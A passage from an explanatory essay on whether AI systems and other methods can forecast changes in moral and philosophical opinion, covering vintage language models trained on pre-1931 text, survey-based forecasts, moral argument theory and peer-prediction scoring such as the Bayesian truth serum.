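Developers of vintage language models avoid this problem by training from scratch on text from before a historical date, so the model has no later knowledge to suppress. The largest one described in detail is Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). They trained it on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. They stopped at the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to that date.

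| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | several dates, 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| ChronoGPT | every year, 1999 to 2024 | under 2 billion | about 70 billion tokens |

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) introduced TypewriterLM in *A Language Model from 1913*. Nearly 98 percent of its training text is books from Harvard's libraries. A team of economic historians built Ranke-4B. ChronoGPT is a family of models for financial research, which He, Lv and colleagues (2025) turned into a set of chatbots in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*.

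Levine and colleagues planned to release a much more capable successor to Talkie, at about the level of GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. They estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), which cites Talkie's page as of August 2026, still describes the 13-billion-parameter version as one of the largest models of its kind.

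### Surprise at later events

So far, the evidence on whether vintage models can anticipate the future comes from measuring surprise. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text. The less probable the text, the higher the surprise:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

For example, if a description is 80 bytes long (about 80 letters and spaces) and the model gives it a probability of 2⁻⁹⁶, the surprise is 96 ÷ 80, or 1.2 bits per byte.

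Levine and colleagues measured Talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times feature "On This Day". Its surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues did the same for TypewriterLM, using 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, dated from 1700 to 2025. Its surprise rose around its 1913 cutoff, while a modern model's stayed flat.

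These results show that the cutoffs are mostly real. They are weak evidence about foresight, because the probability a model assigns to a sentence depends on the wording as well as on the event described. A model trained on text up to 1930 may assign a low probability to a sentence about a "television debate" just because the word "television" was rare in its training data. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) measured this effect in small models trained on Polish text up to 1918. In matched sentences, the largest model's surprisal was about 3.1 bits per byte higher for words that came into use after 1918 than for words of the period. Modern Polish models showed no such gap.

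A developer could get closer to a forecast by comparing two sentences that differ only in the outcome, such as "By 1960 most philosophers accepted the verification principle" and the same sentence with "rejected". If the model's total surprisal is 70 bits for the first and 72 for the second, it assigns the first four times the probability (2²). Some of that difference may come from "accepted" being more common in such sentences. The developer can estimate this effect by measuring the difference for the same pair with a made-up doctrine, then subtract it from the original difference.

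Neither team reports asking its model for probabilities of later events and scoring them against what happened. Luo and colleagues mention such forecasting as a possible future use.

### Leaks

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws. It also has some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered their text for anachronisms, but modern text can still get through when a library records the wrong date for a modern book, or when a modern editor adds an introduction or footnotes to an old one.

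Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries catalogue journals and other series. The catalogue may give only the year a series began, so a filter that relies on that year lets in later volumes too. A backtest on philosophy is especially exposed to this problem because some of its major journals are old. *Mind* began in 1876 and *The Philosophical Review* in 1892, so a 1950 article in either one explaining why the verification principle failed could be dated to the 19th century.

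Even very careful filtering misses some text that is too recent. Kocur audited his Polish texts before training, but later found that between 0.04 and 0.38 percent of the material was certainly or possibly too recent. If only 0.04 percent of Talkie's training text were too recent, that would be about 100 million tokens, or several hundred books, which could include an encyclopedia that describes positivism as dead.

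Testing for leaks is also difficult. Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about 1,744 events and had a modern model mark the answers. The conversational version of Talkie gave the right year and some correct details for 34.5 percent of the events before its cutoff and 0.0 percent of those after it. By a looser standard that ignored the year, the figures were 53.3 and 0.9 percent. But a model that can't recall most of the events it was supposed to read about will also fail to recall much of what leaked. Luo and colleagues add that their test wouldn't detect leaked social values, which matter most for forecasts of moral opinion.

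The ChronoGPT models have the same difficulty. He et al. asked each one to complete a list of American presidents, and none correctly named a president elected after its cutoff. This is some evidence that the models had not seen later text, but the model with a 2016 cutoff also failed to name Barack Obama as the winner in 2008.

### Modern judges and old scans

To make Talkie answer questions instead of only continuing text, Levine and colleagues first trained it on examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then trained it to produce answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated higher, and finally trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. A model meant to represent 1930 was therefore influenced in part by 2026 models, and one early version wrote in listicles after this training.

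This might not matter much for a question about dates, but in a backtest on philosophy the judge could teach the model which arguments sound good today. Luo and colleagues mostly avoided this by building TypewriterLM's training answers from words in pre-1913 documents. A developer could also use the version of Talkie without conversational training, but it gave fully correct answers about only 2.9 percent of the events before its cutoff, compared with 34.5 percent for the conversational version.

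Old text is also poor training material because scanning and transcribing it introduces errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Modern transcription software makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

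As a result, vintage models are weak for their size. On a set of easier school science questions, Talkie scored 55.8 percent. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters, scored 50.8 percent, and the modern Qwen3-4B scored 77.4 percent. Talkie has written a few correct one-line computer programs after seeing examples, which is impressive for a model that has never read about digital computers, but following Church's proof against Ayer is much harder.

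This weakness makes a failed backtest hard to interpret. If Talkie couldn't predict the decline of the verification principle, perhaps nobody in 1930 could have, or perhaps Talkie isn't good enough at philosophy. He et al. met the same problem when they used their models to trade shares on the news. ChronoGPT's risk-adjusted return was 54 percent of a larger modern model's. The modern model's advantage could come from hindsight or greater ability, and the comparison can't show how much comes from each.

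### ProgressGym

The most ambitious attempt to test predictions of moral change predates these models. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, worry that AI systems trained on today's preferences will entrench today's moral mistakes. They want systems that learn how moral views change and can stay ahead of the change. Their test uses nine centuries of text, from the 13th to the 21st:

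1. They took Llama 3, a modern model, and trained it further on the text of one century at a time. This produced nine models in each of two sizes. Each model stands in for the people of its century.
2. They put 5,104 questions about morality and worldview to each model and summarised the answers as 19 numbers, such as how strongly the model favours loyalty or avoiding harm.
3. In the prediction test, a method for training AI systems receives the centuries in order. At each step it sees the preferences of the current century's model and those before it, and uses them to train an AI.
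4. They compared the AI's 19 numbers with those of the century models, giving more weight to later centuries. A perfect score is 45.

They compared a method that trains the AI on the current century's preferences with methods that extend past trends one or two centuries ahead. They ran each method with two standard training techniques, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The table gives the better of two versions in each case.

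| Method | Score with DPO | Score with RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the current century | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| Extend the trend one century | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Extend the trend two centuries | 30.1 | 29.5 |

The method that makes no predictions, which is close to the no-change baseline, got the best result. Extending trends helped with RLHF, but those results were unstable, and one version of the one-century method scored only 5.1. Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory and far from conclusive.

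ProgressGym also can't show whether anyone could have foreseen moral change, because Llama 3 was trained on modern text before it was trained on any from the 13th century. Qiu and colleagues say that their models may reflect historical values poorly. On some groups of questions, the models for all nine centuries gave very similar answers, so it is easy to do well by predicting no change. Almost all the texts are in English, and the researchers used another modern model to clean them up and translate older language into modern English.

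The century-long steps are too long to show some of the most interesting changes. Eugenics rose and collapsed between the 1880s and the middle of the 20th century, so neither a model of the whole 19th century nor one of the whole 20th would show the reversal. Treating closeness to later centuries as progress also assumes that later opinion is better. And the outcome being forecast is always another model's answers to a questionnaire, which may differ a lot from what people of that century believed.

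### Holding a view and forecasting one

ProgressGym scores an AI on the values it expresses, which are easy to confuse with its forecasts. Someone in 1930 could have disapproved of contraception while expecting most people to accept it by 1970. A good vintage forecaster would likewise give different answers to "Is this wrong?" and "Will most people think this is wrong in 1970?"

Yakura and colleagues have tested only the first kind of question. They chose twelve contested moral topics from old opinion polls, including married women's paid work, spanking, capital punishment and interracial marriage. They had Talkie and GPT-5.5 complete sentences such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is", which Talkie completed with "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". The two models gave opposing answers on ten of the twelve topics.

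The researchers compared Talkie's answers on eight of the topics with the oldest available polls, and Talkie agreed with the majority on five. This is only a rough check that Talkie sounds like its period, because the polls date from 1936 or later, some of them decades later. The ten disagreements also don't measure moral change in general, because the researchers looked for contested topics, and partly for those on which opinion had moved most.

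They also don't show foresight. If Talkie's answer had favored interracial marriage, it might have come from a minority view in the 1920s, or from 1990s text that leaked into the training data. To test foresight, somebody would have to ask Talkie what share of Americans will approve of each practice in 1970 or 2000, and compare its answers with the later polls.

Getting a usable forecast from such a model takes care. When Yakura and colleagues prompted Talkie with "For a woman to end a pregnancy is", it wrote about childbirth, and when they ended a sentence with "because", it repeated its verdict as the reason. They collected 25 answers to each item because the answers often varied. A developer who wants probabilities should try several wordings and check that the stated probabilities are realistic. The 1913 version of Ranke-4B would be useful for this, because the developer could score its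 forecasts for the 1920s before using the same wordings on later models.

### A backtest on positivism

A full backtest on positivism could combine these pieces. The design below is a suggestion that nobody appears to have carried out.

Talkie's text is mostly English and stops at the end of 1930, which is a little early for this test, because the Vienna Circle's members wrote mostly in German and Ayer's book appeared only in 1936. Text up to the end of 1946 could include both editions of the book but not Church's 1949 review. Ranke-4B has a version that stops in 1946, but it has only 4 billion parameters. Training a larger one may have to wait until copyright expires. Under the American 95-year rule, that happens in 2032 for a work published in 1936 and in 2042 for one published in 1946.

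A developer could avoid the wait by giving the 1930 model the later documents in its prompt. TypewriterLM can take in about 8,000 tokens at once, which is enough for Ayer's statement of the principle and Church's two pages, though not for a book. To keep hindsight out of the selection, the developer should choose documents for every doctrine by the same rule, such as including the first three reviews of its main book.

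There is one question for each doctrine that has its own article in a philosophical dictionary of 1930, and another for the verification principle, separate from positivism as a whole. The model forecasts what share of the journal articles published in 1956–1960 that take a side on the doctrine will defend it. Human readers who haven't seen the forecasts then label a sample of the articles. No survey from 1960 exists, so published views have to stand in for private ones.

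Using the whole dictionary brings in views that were respectable in 1930 but didn't triumph, such as idealism and vitalism, the theory that living things contain something beyond physics and chemistry. Questions about these views will expose a model that predicts every new movement will win. So will questions about positivism itself, which was new, confident and admired by scientists but didn't triumph either. A developer should also add questions that nobody in 1930 could answer, such as which of two unknown students will become a famous philosopher. If a vintage model does much better than chance on them, later text has leaked into its training data. Running a modern model on all the questions would show how a model scores with full hindsight.

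The no-change baseline predicts that the share of articles defending each doctrine will stay at its 1926–1930 level. A second baseline should predict that each doctrine loses the average amount of support, because doctrines tend to enter dictionaries when they are popular. If 30 of 40 doctrines lose support, a model that always predicts decline gets 75 percent of the directions right without using any of the arguments.

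### How few shifts there are

Forty doctrines sounds like a reasonable sample, but their fates aren't independent. When analytic philosophers took over the leading American departments, idealism and speculative metaphysics lost ground together. A standard formula converts a number of related cases into the equivalent number of independent ones:

independent cases = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of doctrines and r is how strongly their outcomes move together, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

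| Doctrines | If r = 0.05 | If r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 40 | 13.6 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 18.3 | 4.9 |

If r is 0.2, the doctrines from one period can't provide more information than five independent ones would, however many the developer tests. The developer can get past that limit only by testing other periods. Philosophy journals go back to about 1876, which leaves room for four separate 30-year windows, starting in 1880, 1910, 1940 and 1970. Together they would provide the equivalent of at most 20 independent shifts. Vintage models with cutoffs close to the first three dates already exist. For 1970, Luo and colleagues mention a family of models with cutoffs as late as 1963, but those models have only 110 million parameters.

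Suppose a fair baseline gets the direction of a shift right half the time. With 20 independent shifts, a model would need at least 15 right to make luck an unlikely explanation, since guessing would do that well only 2 percent of the time. A model that is right 70 percent of the time on average would reach 15 in only 42 percent of such tests, while one that is right 90 percent of the time would almost always reach it. If r, the correlation between shifts in the same window, is closer to 0.05, then 40 doctrines in each window are worth about 54 independent shifts, and the 70 percent model would pass about nine times in ten. Nobody has measured r, though a researcher could get a rough estimate from how the topics in Weatherson's journals rose and fell together.

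For one period, philosophers' own survey answers could supply the outcome. He and colleagues' model with a 2009 cutoff could be asked to forecast the 2020 PhilPapers results from the 2009 ones. But most of those answers barely changed between the two surveys, and the model is very weak. When He and colleagues asked it to complete the list of presidents, it gave George W. Bush as the winner of the 2008 election.

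## How well can changes in moral opinion be forecast today?

The PhilPapers surveys cover one eleven-year interval, but the General Social Survey has repeatedly asked Americans some of its moral questions since 1972. In his February 2026 preprint, Ghenis used the General Social Survey data to test his idea of aligning AI to forecasts of people's values. The public's opinions have moved much further than philosophers', which makes forecasting skill easier to detect.

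### Sixteen questions, 2010 to 2024

Ghenis gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model, the results of 16 survey questions up to 2010 and asked it to predict the results for 2024. For each question he tracked one answer, usually the more liberal one. The table shows seven of the questions.

| Answer | 2010 | Model's forecast for 2024 | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country spends too little on health | 60% | 80% | 74% |
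| Marijuana should be legal | 48% | 60% | 68% |
| Sex before marriage is not wrong | 53% | 56% | 65% |
| Abortion should be legal for any reason | 44% | 46% | 60% |
| The country spends too little on racial issues | 34% | 37% | 51% |
| Opposes the death penalty | 32% | 30% | 40% |
| Most people can be trusted | 33% | 31% | 25% |

Across all 16 questions, the model's average error was 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for the no-change baseline. Its skill score, calculated from Ghenis's figures, is 0.49.

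More than half of that advantage comes from the questions on health spending and marijuana, and without them the skill falls to 0.33. On the other 14 questions, the model predicted a change of only two or three points. Adding three points to every 2010 figure would have given an average error of 7.5 points.

Ghenis writes that the model got the direction of change right on 15 of the 16 questions, but two are marked wrong in his table. The model predicted that opposition to the death penalty would fall, and it rose. It also predicted that more people would call themselves liberal, and the share didn't change. The correct score is therefore 14 out of 16. A forecaster who always predicted a rise would have scored 13, because the tracked answer gained support on 13 of the questions.

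The model's training text also ran to September 2021, so, as Ghenis concedes, it may have covered most of the forecast period. By 2018, acceptance of sex before marriage had already reached 62 percent, three-quarters of the way from the 2010 figure to the 2024 one. The model forecast only 56 percent, so it doesn't seem to have used the later surveys on that question. Its forecast for abortion was also below the 2018 figure. The large rise it predicted for marijuana could have come from later data in its training text or from extending a trend that was already steep in 2010.

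### A forecast that could not have leaked

Ghenis's cleaner test used GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023, to predict the results of a survey conducted from April to December 2024. Acceptance of same-sex relations had risen from 13 percent in 1990 to 62 percent in 2021. The model forecast 69 percent for 2024, with a 90 percent interval of 66 to 72, but the survey found 54.7 percent. Assuming no change since 2021 would have produced an error of about 7 points, half the model's error of 14. The model also missed on marijuana, forecasting 73 percent, with an interval of 70 to 76, when the survey found 68.5 percent.

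The prompt may have made this harder than necessary. It gave the year as 2021 and included no later results, although the 2022 survey had already found a slight dip, to 61 percent. A forecaster in early 2024 would have known that the rise had stalled.

In *Simulating Values*, Ghenis reports a wider test with GPT-4o on 17 questions, and says that it beat simple baselines by a factor of 2.2:

| Method | Average error in points |
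|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.8 |
| Extending the past trend in a straight line | 7.2 |
| Average of all past surveys | 10.6 |

The factor of 2.2 comes from a comparison with the average of all past surveys, which is a very weak forecast for any opinion that has been rising for decades. Compared with the straight line, the factor is 1.5. The comparison doesn't include the no-change baseline, which may well have been the most accurate. For the six questions where Ghenis's preprint gives both 2021 and 2024 results, the results moved by an average of only 3.3 points. Those six are not the full set, so this is suggestive at best.

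The chapter also puts acceptance of same-sex relations at 72 percent in 2022, which would make the fall 17 points. The preprint's figure of 61 percent fits the surveys before and after it much better.

### Why acceptance fell

Between 2021 and 2024, acceptance fell by 10 points among people aged 18 to 29 (from 79 to 69 percent) and those aged 45 to 64, and by 7 or 8 points in the other two age groups. Generational replacement can't explain the decline, because young adults were still more accepting than people over 65, at 69 percent compared with 45. If 5 percent of the population had turned over in those three years, replacement alone would have raised acceptance by about one point.

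The survey used face-to-face interviews until the pandemic, a mix of web, phone and in-person interviews in 2021, and mainly the web after that. Ghenis suggests that people may be more candid about sensitive subjects when no interviewer is present. That could explain a break in 2021 or 2022, but it doesn't easily explain a fall from 61 to 55 percent between 2022 and 2024, when the method stayed much the same.

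The mix of respondents may have mattered too. Acceptance fell by 5 points among Democrats, 2 among independents and 7 among Republicans, which can't average out to the overall fall of 7 points unless nearly everyone is a Republican. So the 2024 sample probably had a larger share of Republicans than the 2021 sample, either because people had changed party or because different people replied. Ghenis thinks some of the fall was a political backlash, which researchers have often seen after a minority gains rights.

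### The appeal to values after reflection

Ghenis thinks the fall is probably noise. Acceptance rose by 51 points between 1973 and 2021, and he expects the rise to resume once a polarised election year has passed. He also argues that forecasts should specify conditions instead of dates, because what matters for AI is what people would think after reflection and without scarcity, not what they will think in 2027.

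He is right that one bad survey doesn't refute a 48-year trend. But the rest of this reply gives up the testability that made forecasting an attractive alternative to philosophers' idealised values. Nobody can score a forecast about a world without scarcity or about the end of inquiry. All his own tests used surveys from specific years, and if a correct forecast for 2024 is evidence that a model understands how values change, an incorrect one is evidence against it.

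Anyone who treats the rise as signal and the fall as noise also needs a standard for telling them apart. In 1935, for example, a supporter of eugenics could have dismissed geneticists' growing doubts as a short-term fluctuation in a fifty-year trend.

Ghenis offers one piece of evidence about life without scarcity. In 2024, 67 percent of the richest quarter of respondents accepted same-sex relations, compared with 43 percent of the poorest quarter. He treats this gap as a rough measure of how far values could move as AI makes everyone richer, though he grants that education or city life might explain it. Even if income explained the whole gap, giving everyone the views of the richest quarter would raise acceptance to only 67 percent, below the 80 percent his model forecasts for 2100. Richer respondents also haven't necessarily thought more carefully about ethics.

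His long-range forecasts for this question are 66 percent in 2030, 75 percent in 2050 and 80 percent in 2100. He says that the uncertainty grows with the horizon, but the 80 percent interval is 22 points wide for both 2050 and 2100. He widened the model's own intervals by 21 percent to fit its errors between 2021 and 2024, but errors over three years are poor evidence about errors over 76 years. One of the intervals for marijuana extends to 103 percent.

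The 2030 forecast is the most useful of these because it can be checked soon. Its interval is 57 to 75 percent, so a result near the 2024 level would be evidence against it.

Ghenis is more cautious about how developers should use such forecasts than his four-step plan suggests. He says that predicting a value doesn't justify it, and he would not let anyone override people's present wishes based on a forecast without a democratic mandate. He also leaves open whether to turn a distribution of values into a target by voting, averaging or some other method.

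### Predicting change from the arguments

Ghenis's models were given past percentages and a description of each question. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) start instead from the arguments people use. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, they tested moral argument theory. According to this theory, arguments about harm, fairness and liberty can persuade nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuade only conservatives. The theory predicts that an opinion will spread if it has an "argument advantage", meaning that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty favour it over its opposite.

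Suppose that 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives are each evenly split on gay marriage, and that over a year everyone hears one argument from a randomly chosen person (invented numbers):

- Of the 500 liberals who oppose gay marriage, 250 hear an argument for it. If it persuades 10 percent of them, 25 switch.
- Of the 500 liberals who support it, 250 hear an argument against it. These arguments mostly appeal to authority or purity, so suppose they persuade only 6 percent, or 15 people.
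- Conservatives find both kinds of argument equally persuasive, so 25 of them switch in each direction.

Support rises to 51 percent among liberals and stays at 50 percent among conservatives. The next year, everyone hears slightly more arguments for gay marriage than against it, so support begins to rise among conservatives too. Change is faster when the argument advantage is larger and when there are more liberals.

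Strimling and colleagues measured the advantage by surveying 965 people in the United States and Greece. Participants rated from 0 to 1 how well various arguments could support each side of an issue. If the arguments about harm, fairness and liberty average 0.7 for an opinion and 0.2 for its opposite, the opinion's advantage is 0.5. The American and Greek ratings were almost identical.

The researchers then compared these advantages with changes in opinion on 33 issues in up to 94 societies, using international surveys that go back to the 1980s. In their preregistered analysis, the correlation between advantage and change was 0.87 for ten issues from one group of surveys and 0.54 for 15 issues from another. With all the available data it was 0.63. These estimates are imprecise, and the correlation estimated at 0.54 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.83.

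In their published figures, the theory predicted the direction of change well only when one side's arguments had a clear advantage. Opinion moved toward the favored side on 18 of the 22 issues where that advantage was at least 0.18. On the other 11 issues, where the arguments were more balanced, opinion moved the predicted way only once, although many of those changes were tiny.

Thirteen of the 18 successes concern sex, marriage, reproduction or gender roles, and some come from nearly identical questions in different surveys. A forecaster who expected people everywhere to become more relaxed about sex and family life would have got those 13 right without rating any arguments.

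The worst forecast was on whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. The arguments strongly favoured equal rights, with an advantage of 0.47, but support fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that growing migration made people worry about its economic and social effects. Their theory assumes that opinion moves only because people exchange arguments, so it can't predict a change in circumstances.

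A more general problem is that people rated the arguments after most of the opinion change had happened. Someone in 1985 might not have thought that fairness had much to do with gay rights, and may think so now partly because the campaign succeeded. The ratings would then contain information about the outcome, much as leaked text does for a language model. Older and younger participants gave very similar ratings, which is some reassurance, but Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages are stable over time.

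Some experimental evidence supports the assumption that arguments about harm and fairness are generally more persuasive, especially to liberals. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues to see which ones swayed them. According to Strimling and colleagues, the results support the assumption. Earlier experiments had mixed results.

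### Forecasts published in advance

The theory has done well on past American data. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* reports a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and opinion trends on 35 policies. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* describes an earlier study of 74 issues over more than 40 years, and says opinion on euthanasia and banning pornography moves slowly because both sides have powerful arguments.

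Opinion on abortion is harder to forecast. *Trends in public opinion*, by Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues, contrasts fast change in opinion on gay rights with opinion on abortion, which had "barely moved at all". Since then, opinion on the two issues has moved in opposite directions for a while. In Ghenis's figures, support for legal abortion for any reason rose from 44 percent in 2010 to 60 percent in 2024. Twelve of those 16 points came by 2021, before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion.

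The fairest test is a forecast that researchers publish before the data exist. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) made predictions for the 2020 General Social Survey before its release, and for years up to 2030. They used a forecast of no change as the benchmark, which is the right comparison. The pandemic delayed the survey to 2021 and its interview method also changed, so some of the measured change in opinion may have come from the new method. The predictions for 2030 should be a better test.

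The theory's predictions depend on which kinds of argument people think support each side, not on whether those arguments are good. In 1925, for example, people might have rated harm arguments as favouring compulsory sterilisation, and the theory would then have predicted growing support for it.

### Simulating whole countries

Work from 2026 uses language models to simulate how values change in particular groups. *Beyond Static Snapshots* predicts the 2017 and 2018 wave of the World Values Survey from the previous two waves. It divides respondents by sex, age, education and income into 28 groups in China and 23 in the United States. One version of the method also gives the model major news events and the model's own estimate of their effects.

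On questions that appeared in all three waves, Qwen3-14B's results for Chinese groups were typical. The model scored 59.8 out of 100 when given only a group's characteristics. Training it on past changes and giving it the group's previous answer raised the score to 71.2, and adding events raised it to 81.8.

The gains are large, but the 59.8 comes from a model that wasn't given the group's previous answer. The main results don't include a baseline that repeats that answer, which could do very well. The researchers recorded only each group's most common answer, so a drop from 60 to 45 percent for one option would count as no change unless another option overtook it. All the models were released years after the 2017 and 2018 surveys, so their training text may have included the results.

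*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 questions from the same survey. It measures how well the models match people's existing answers, so it doesn't test whether they can forecast change. Three of the four models came closest to real answers when asked to predict how people in a country would respond. Telling a model to play someone from that country worked less well. The models did worse on subjects such as trust in institutions than on more prominent cultural differences.

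### Forecasts of philosophers' answers

There seems to be no published test of whether a language model can forecast changes in philosophers' survey answers. The closest thing is the Metaculus series in which people made forecasts about the 2020 PhilPapers survey.

The results for the public don't transfer easily to philosophers. Ghenis chose questions on which opinion had changed in the past, and the public's answers moved by an average of 9.2 points in 14 years. Half of the philosophers' answers moved by 1.8 points or less in 11 years. An average error of 6.4 points is better than predicting no change for the public, but it would be far worse for philosophers. Ghenis's models could also extend trends from decades of surveys, and philosophers haven't yet been surveyed for that long.

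Moral argument theory could cover only part of that survey. It can't make predictions about classical logic or physicalism, because arguments about harm and fairness don't apply to them. It might make a prediction about eating animals, but researchers would first have to measure whether harm arguments against it have an advantage over liberty arguments for it. They could do that now with a few hundred participants, publish the resulting prediction alongside a language model's forecast and the no-change baseline, and score all three against the next survey.

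## Can unverifiable answers be scored without waiting?

We may have to wait until 2031, when the next PhilPapers survey is due, to check a forecast of philosophers' views on eating animals, and no survey will ever settle whether eating animals is wrong. Since the early 2000s, researchers have developed ways to score answers to such questions immediately, by comparing what people say with what they predict others will say. Lehmann (2024) reviews these methods and suggests that the simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and use.

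### Philadelphia and Columbia

Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania will say yes, because it is a large and famous city. The capital is Harrisburg, and the minority who know this will say no. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes also asking everyone what percentage of the others will say yes, then choosing the surprisingly popular answer, the one that more people gave than respondents predicted.

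They use an idealised crowd to explain why this works. Everyone in it knows that 95 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 67 percent would say yes if it weren't, but nobody knows whether it is.

1. Two-thirds of the crowd say yes. Given the evidence they have, they are 67 percent sure of this, so they expect a yes vote of 0.67 × 95 + 0.33 × 67, or about 86 percent.
2. One-third say no and are 83 percent sure. They expect a yes vote of 0.17 × 95 + 0.83 × 67, or about 71 percent.
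3. The average prediction is therefore that 81 percent will say yes and 19 percent will say no.
4. In fact 33 percent say no, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

The correct answer always gets more votes than it would if it were wrong. Nobody is certain which answer is correct, so everyone predicts a vote count between those two numbers, and the average prediction for the correct answer is too low.

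Asking people how confident they are can't replace the second question. Prelec and colleagues show this with an idealised crowd whose votes and confidence levels on whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is) are identical to those in the previous example.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
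| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

### Capitals, skin lesions and art

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions with known answers. The questions covered state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of modern artworks and, for dermatologists, whether skin lesions in photographs were malignant. The surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3 percent less often than the majority's. The reduction in errors was 48 percent on state capitals but only 14 percent on general knowledge. On the questions where people also gave their confidence, the method made 24.2 percent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

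The art results show how a majority vote can go wrong. Most artworks are cheap, and everyone knows this, so a person who doesn't recognise a picture sensibly guesses a low price. A majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every panel member. For a picture worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30 percent chance of putting the price above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10 percent of the time. The surprisingly popular method needed only about 25 percent of the votes to choose the higher price. Something similar could happen in philosophy if most people reject a view for the same familiar reason and a few have seen why that reason fails.

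The method did poorly on general knowledge because most people predicted that answers would split almost evenly. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, the economist Aurelien Baillon says that if everybody predicts 50–50, the surprisingly popular answer is just the majority's answer.

All of these questions had answers that somebody in the crowd might know. Prelec and colleagues say the method finds the best answer given the evidence people have, and this answer can be wrong if the evidence is incomplete or misleading.

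### The Bayesian truth serum

The method depends on people reporting their opinions and predictions honestly. Someone who wants "no" to win could predict a very low "no" vote, which would make the actual vote look surprisingly high. In 2004 Prelec had published a scoring formula that makes this costly, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. A respondent who gives answer k scores

score = ln(xₖ ÷ yₖ) + α × Σ xⱼ × ln(pⱼ ÷ xⱼ)

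- xₖ is the share of respondents who gave answer k.
- yₖ is the average share that respondents predicted for answer k. The average is geometric, which means multiplying all n predictions together and taking the nth root.
- pⱼ is the share that this respondent predicted for answer j.
- Σ means adding up over all the possible answers j.
- α is a positive number that sets how much the predictions count.

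The first part, the information score, is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted and negative if it is less common. The second part, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

In this example, someone in the idealised Philadelphia crowd votes no and predicts a 71 percent yes vote, and α is 1. The geometric average prediction for "no" is 0.180, and the actual share voting no is 0.333.

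- Information score: ln(0.333 ÷ 0.180) = 0.616
- Prediction score: 0.667 × ln(0.714 ÷ 0.667) + 0.333 × ln(0.286 ÷ 0.333) = −0.005
- Total: 0.611

Someone who says yes and predicts 86 percent scores −0.305.

People who think Philadelphia is the capital should still answer "yes", because nobody knows the outcome when they answer and these people expect "yes" to be more common than predicted. The table gives the information score each kind of respondent can expect if everyone else is honest.

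| | Says yes | Says no |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the answer is yes | 0.01 | −0.55 |
| Thinks the answer is no | −0.14 | 0.32 |

Both do best by saying what they think. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy. Prelec's proof needs several assumptions:

- Everyone starts from the same beliefs about how opinion might be divided (a common prior), and differs only in the evidence they have since received.
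- People treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so those with different opinions make different predictions.
- The crowd is large enough that one person's answer hardly changes the shares.

Some evidence supports the second assumption. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) cites a study that asked students to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Those who agreed predicted that 61 percent of other students would agree, while those who refused predicted that 30 percent would.

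Honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone swapped yes and no in both their answers and their predictions, their scores would be exactly the same. People who fill in a survey once are unlikely to coordinate like this, but the problem matters more for language models that train together over thousands of rounds.

Rewarding honest answers also doesn't ensure that they are correct. The truth serum works just as well for "Do you like this wine?", where the only fact is what each person thinks. To get from honest opinions to the right answer, we have to assume that people's opinions depend on which answer is right.

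### Scoring forecasters against each other

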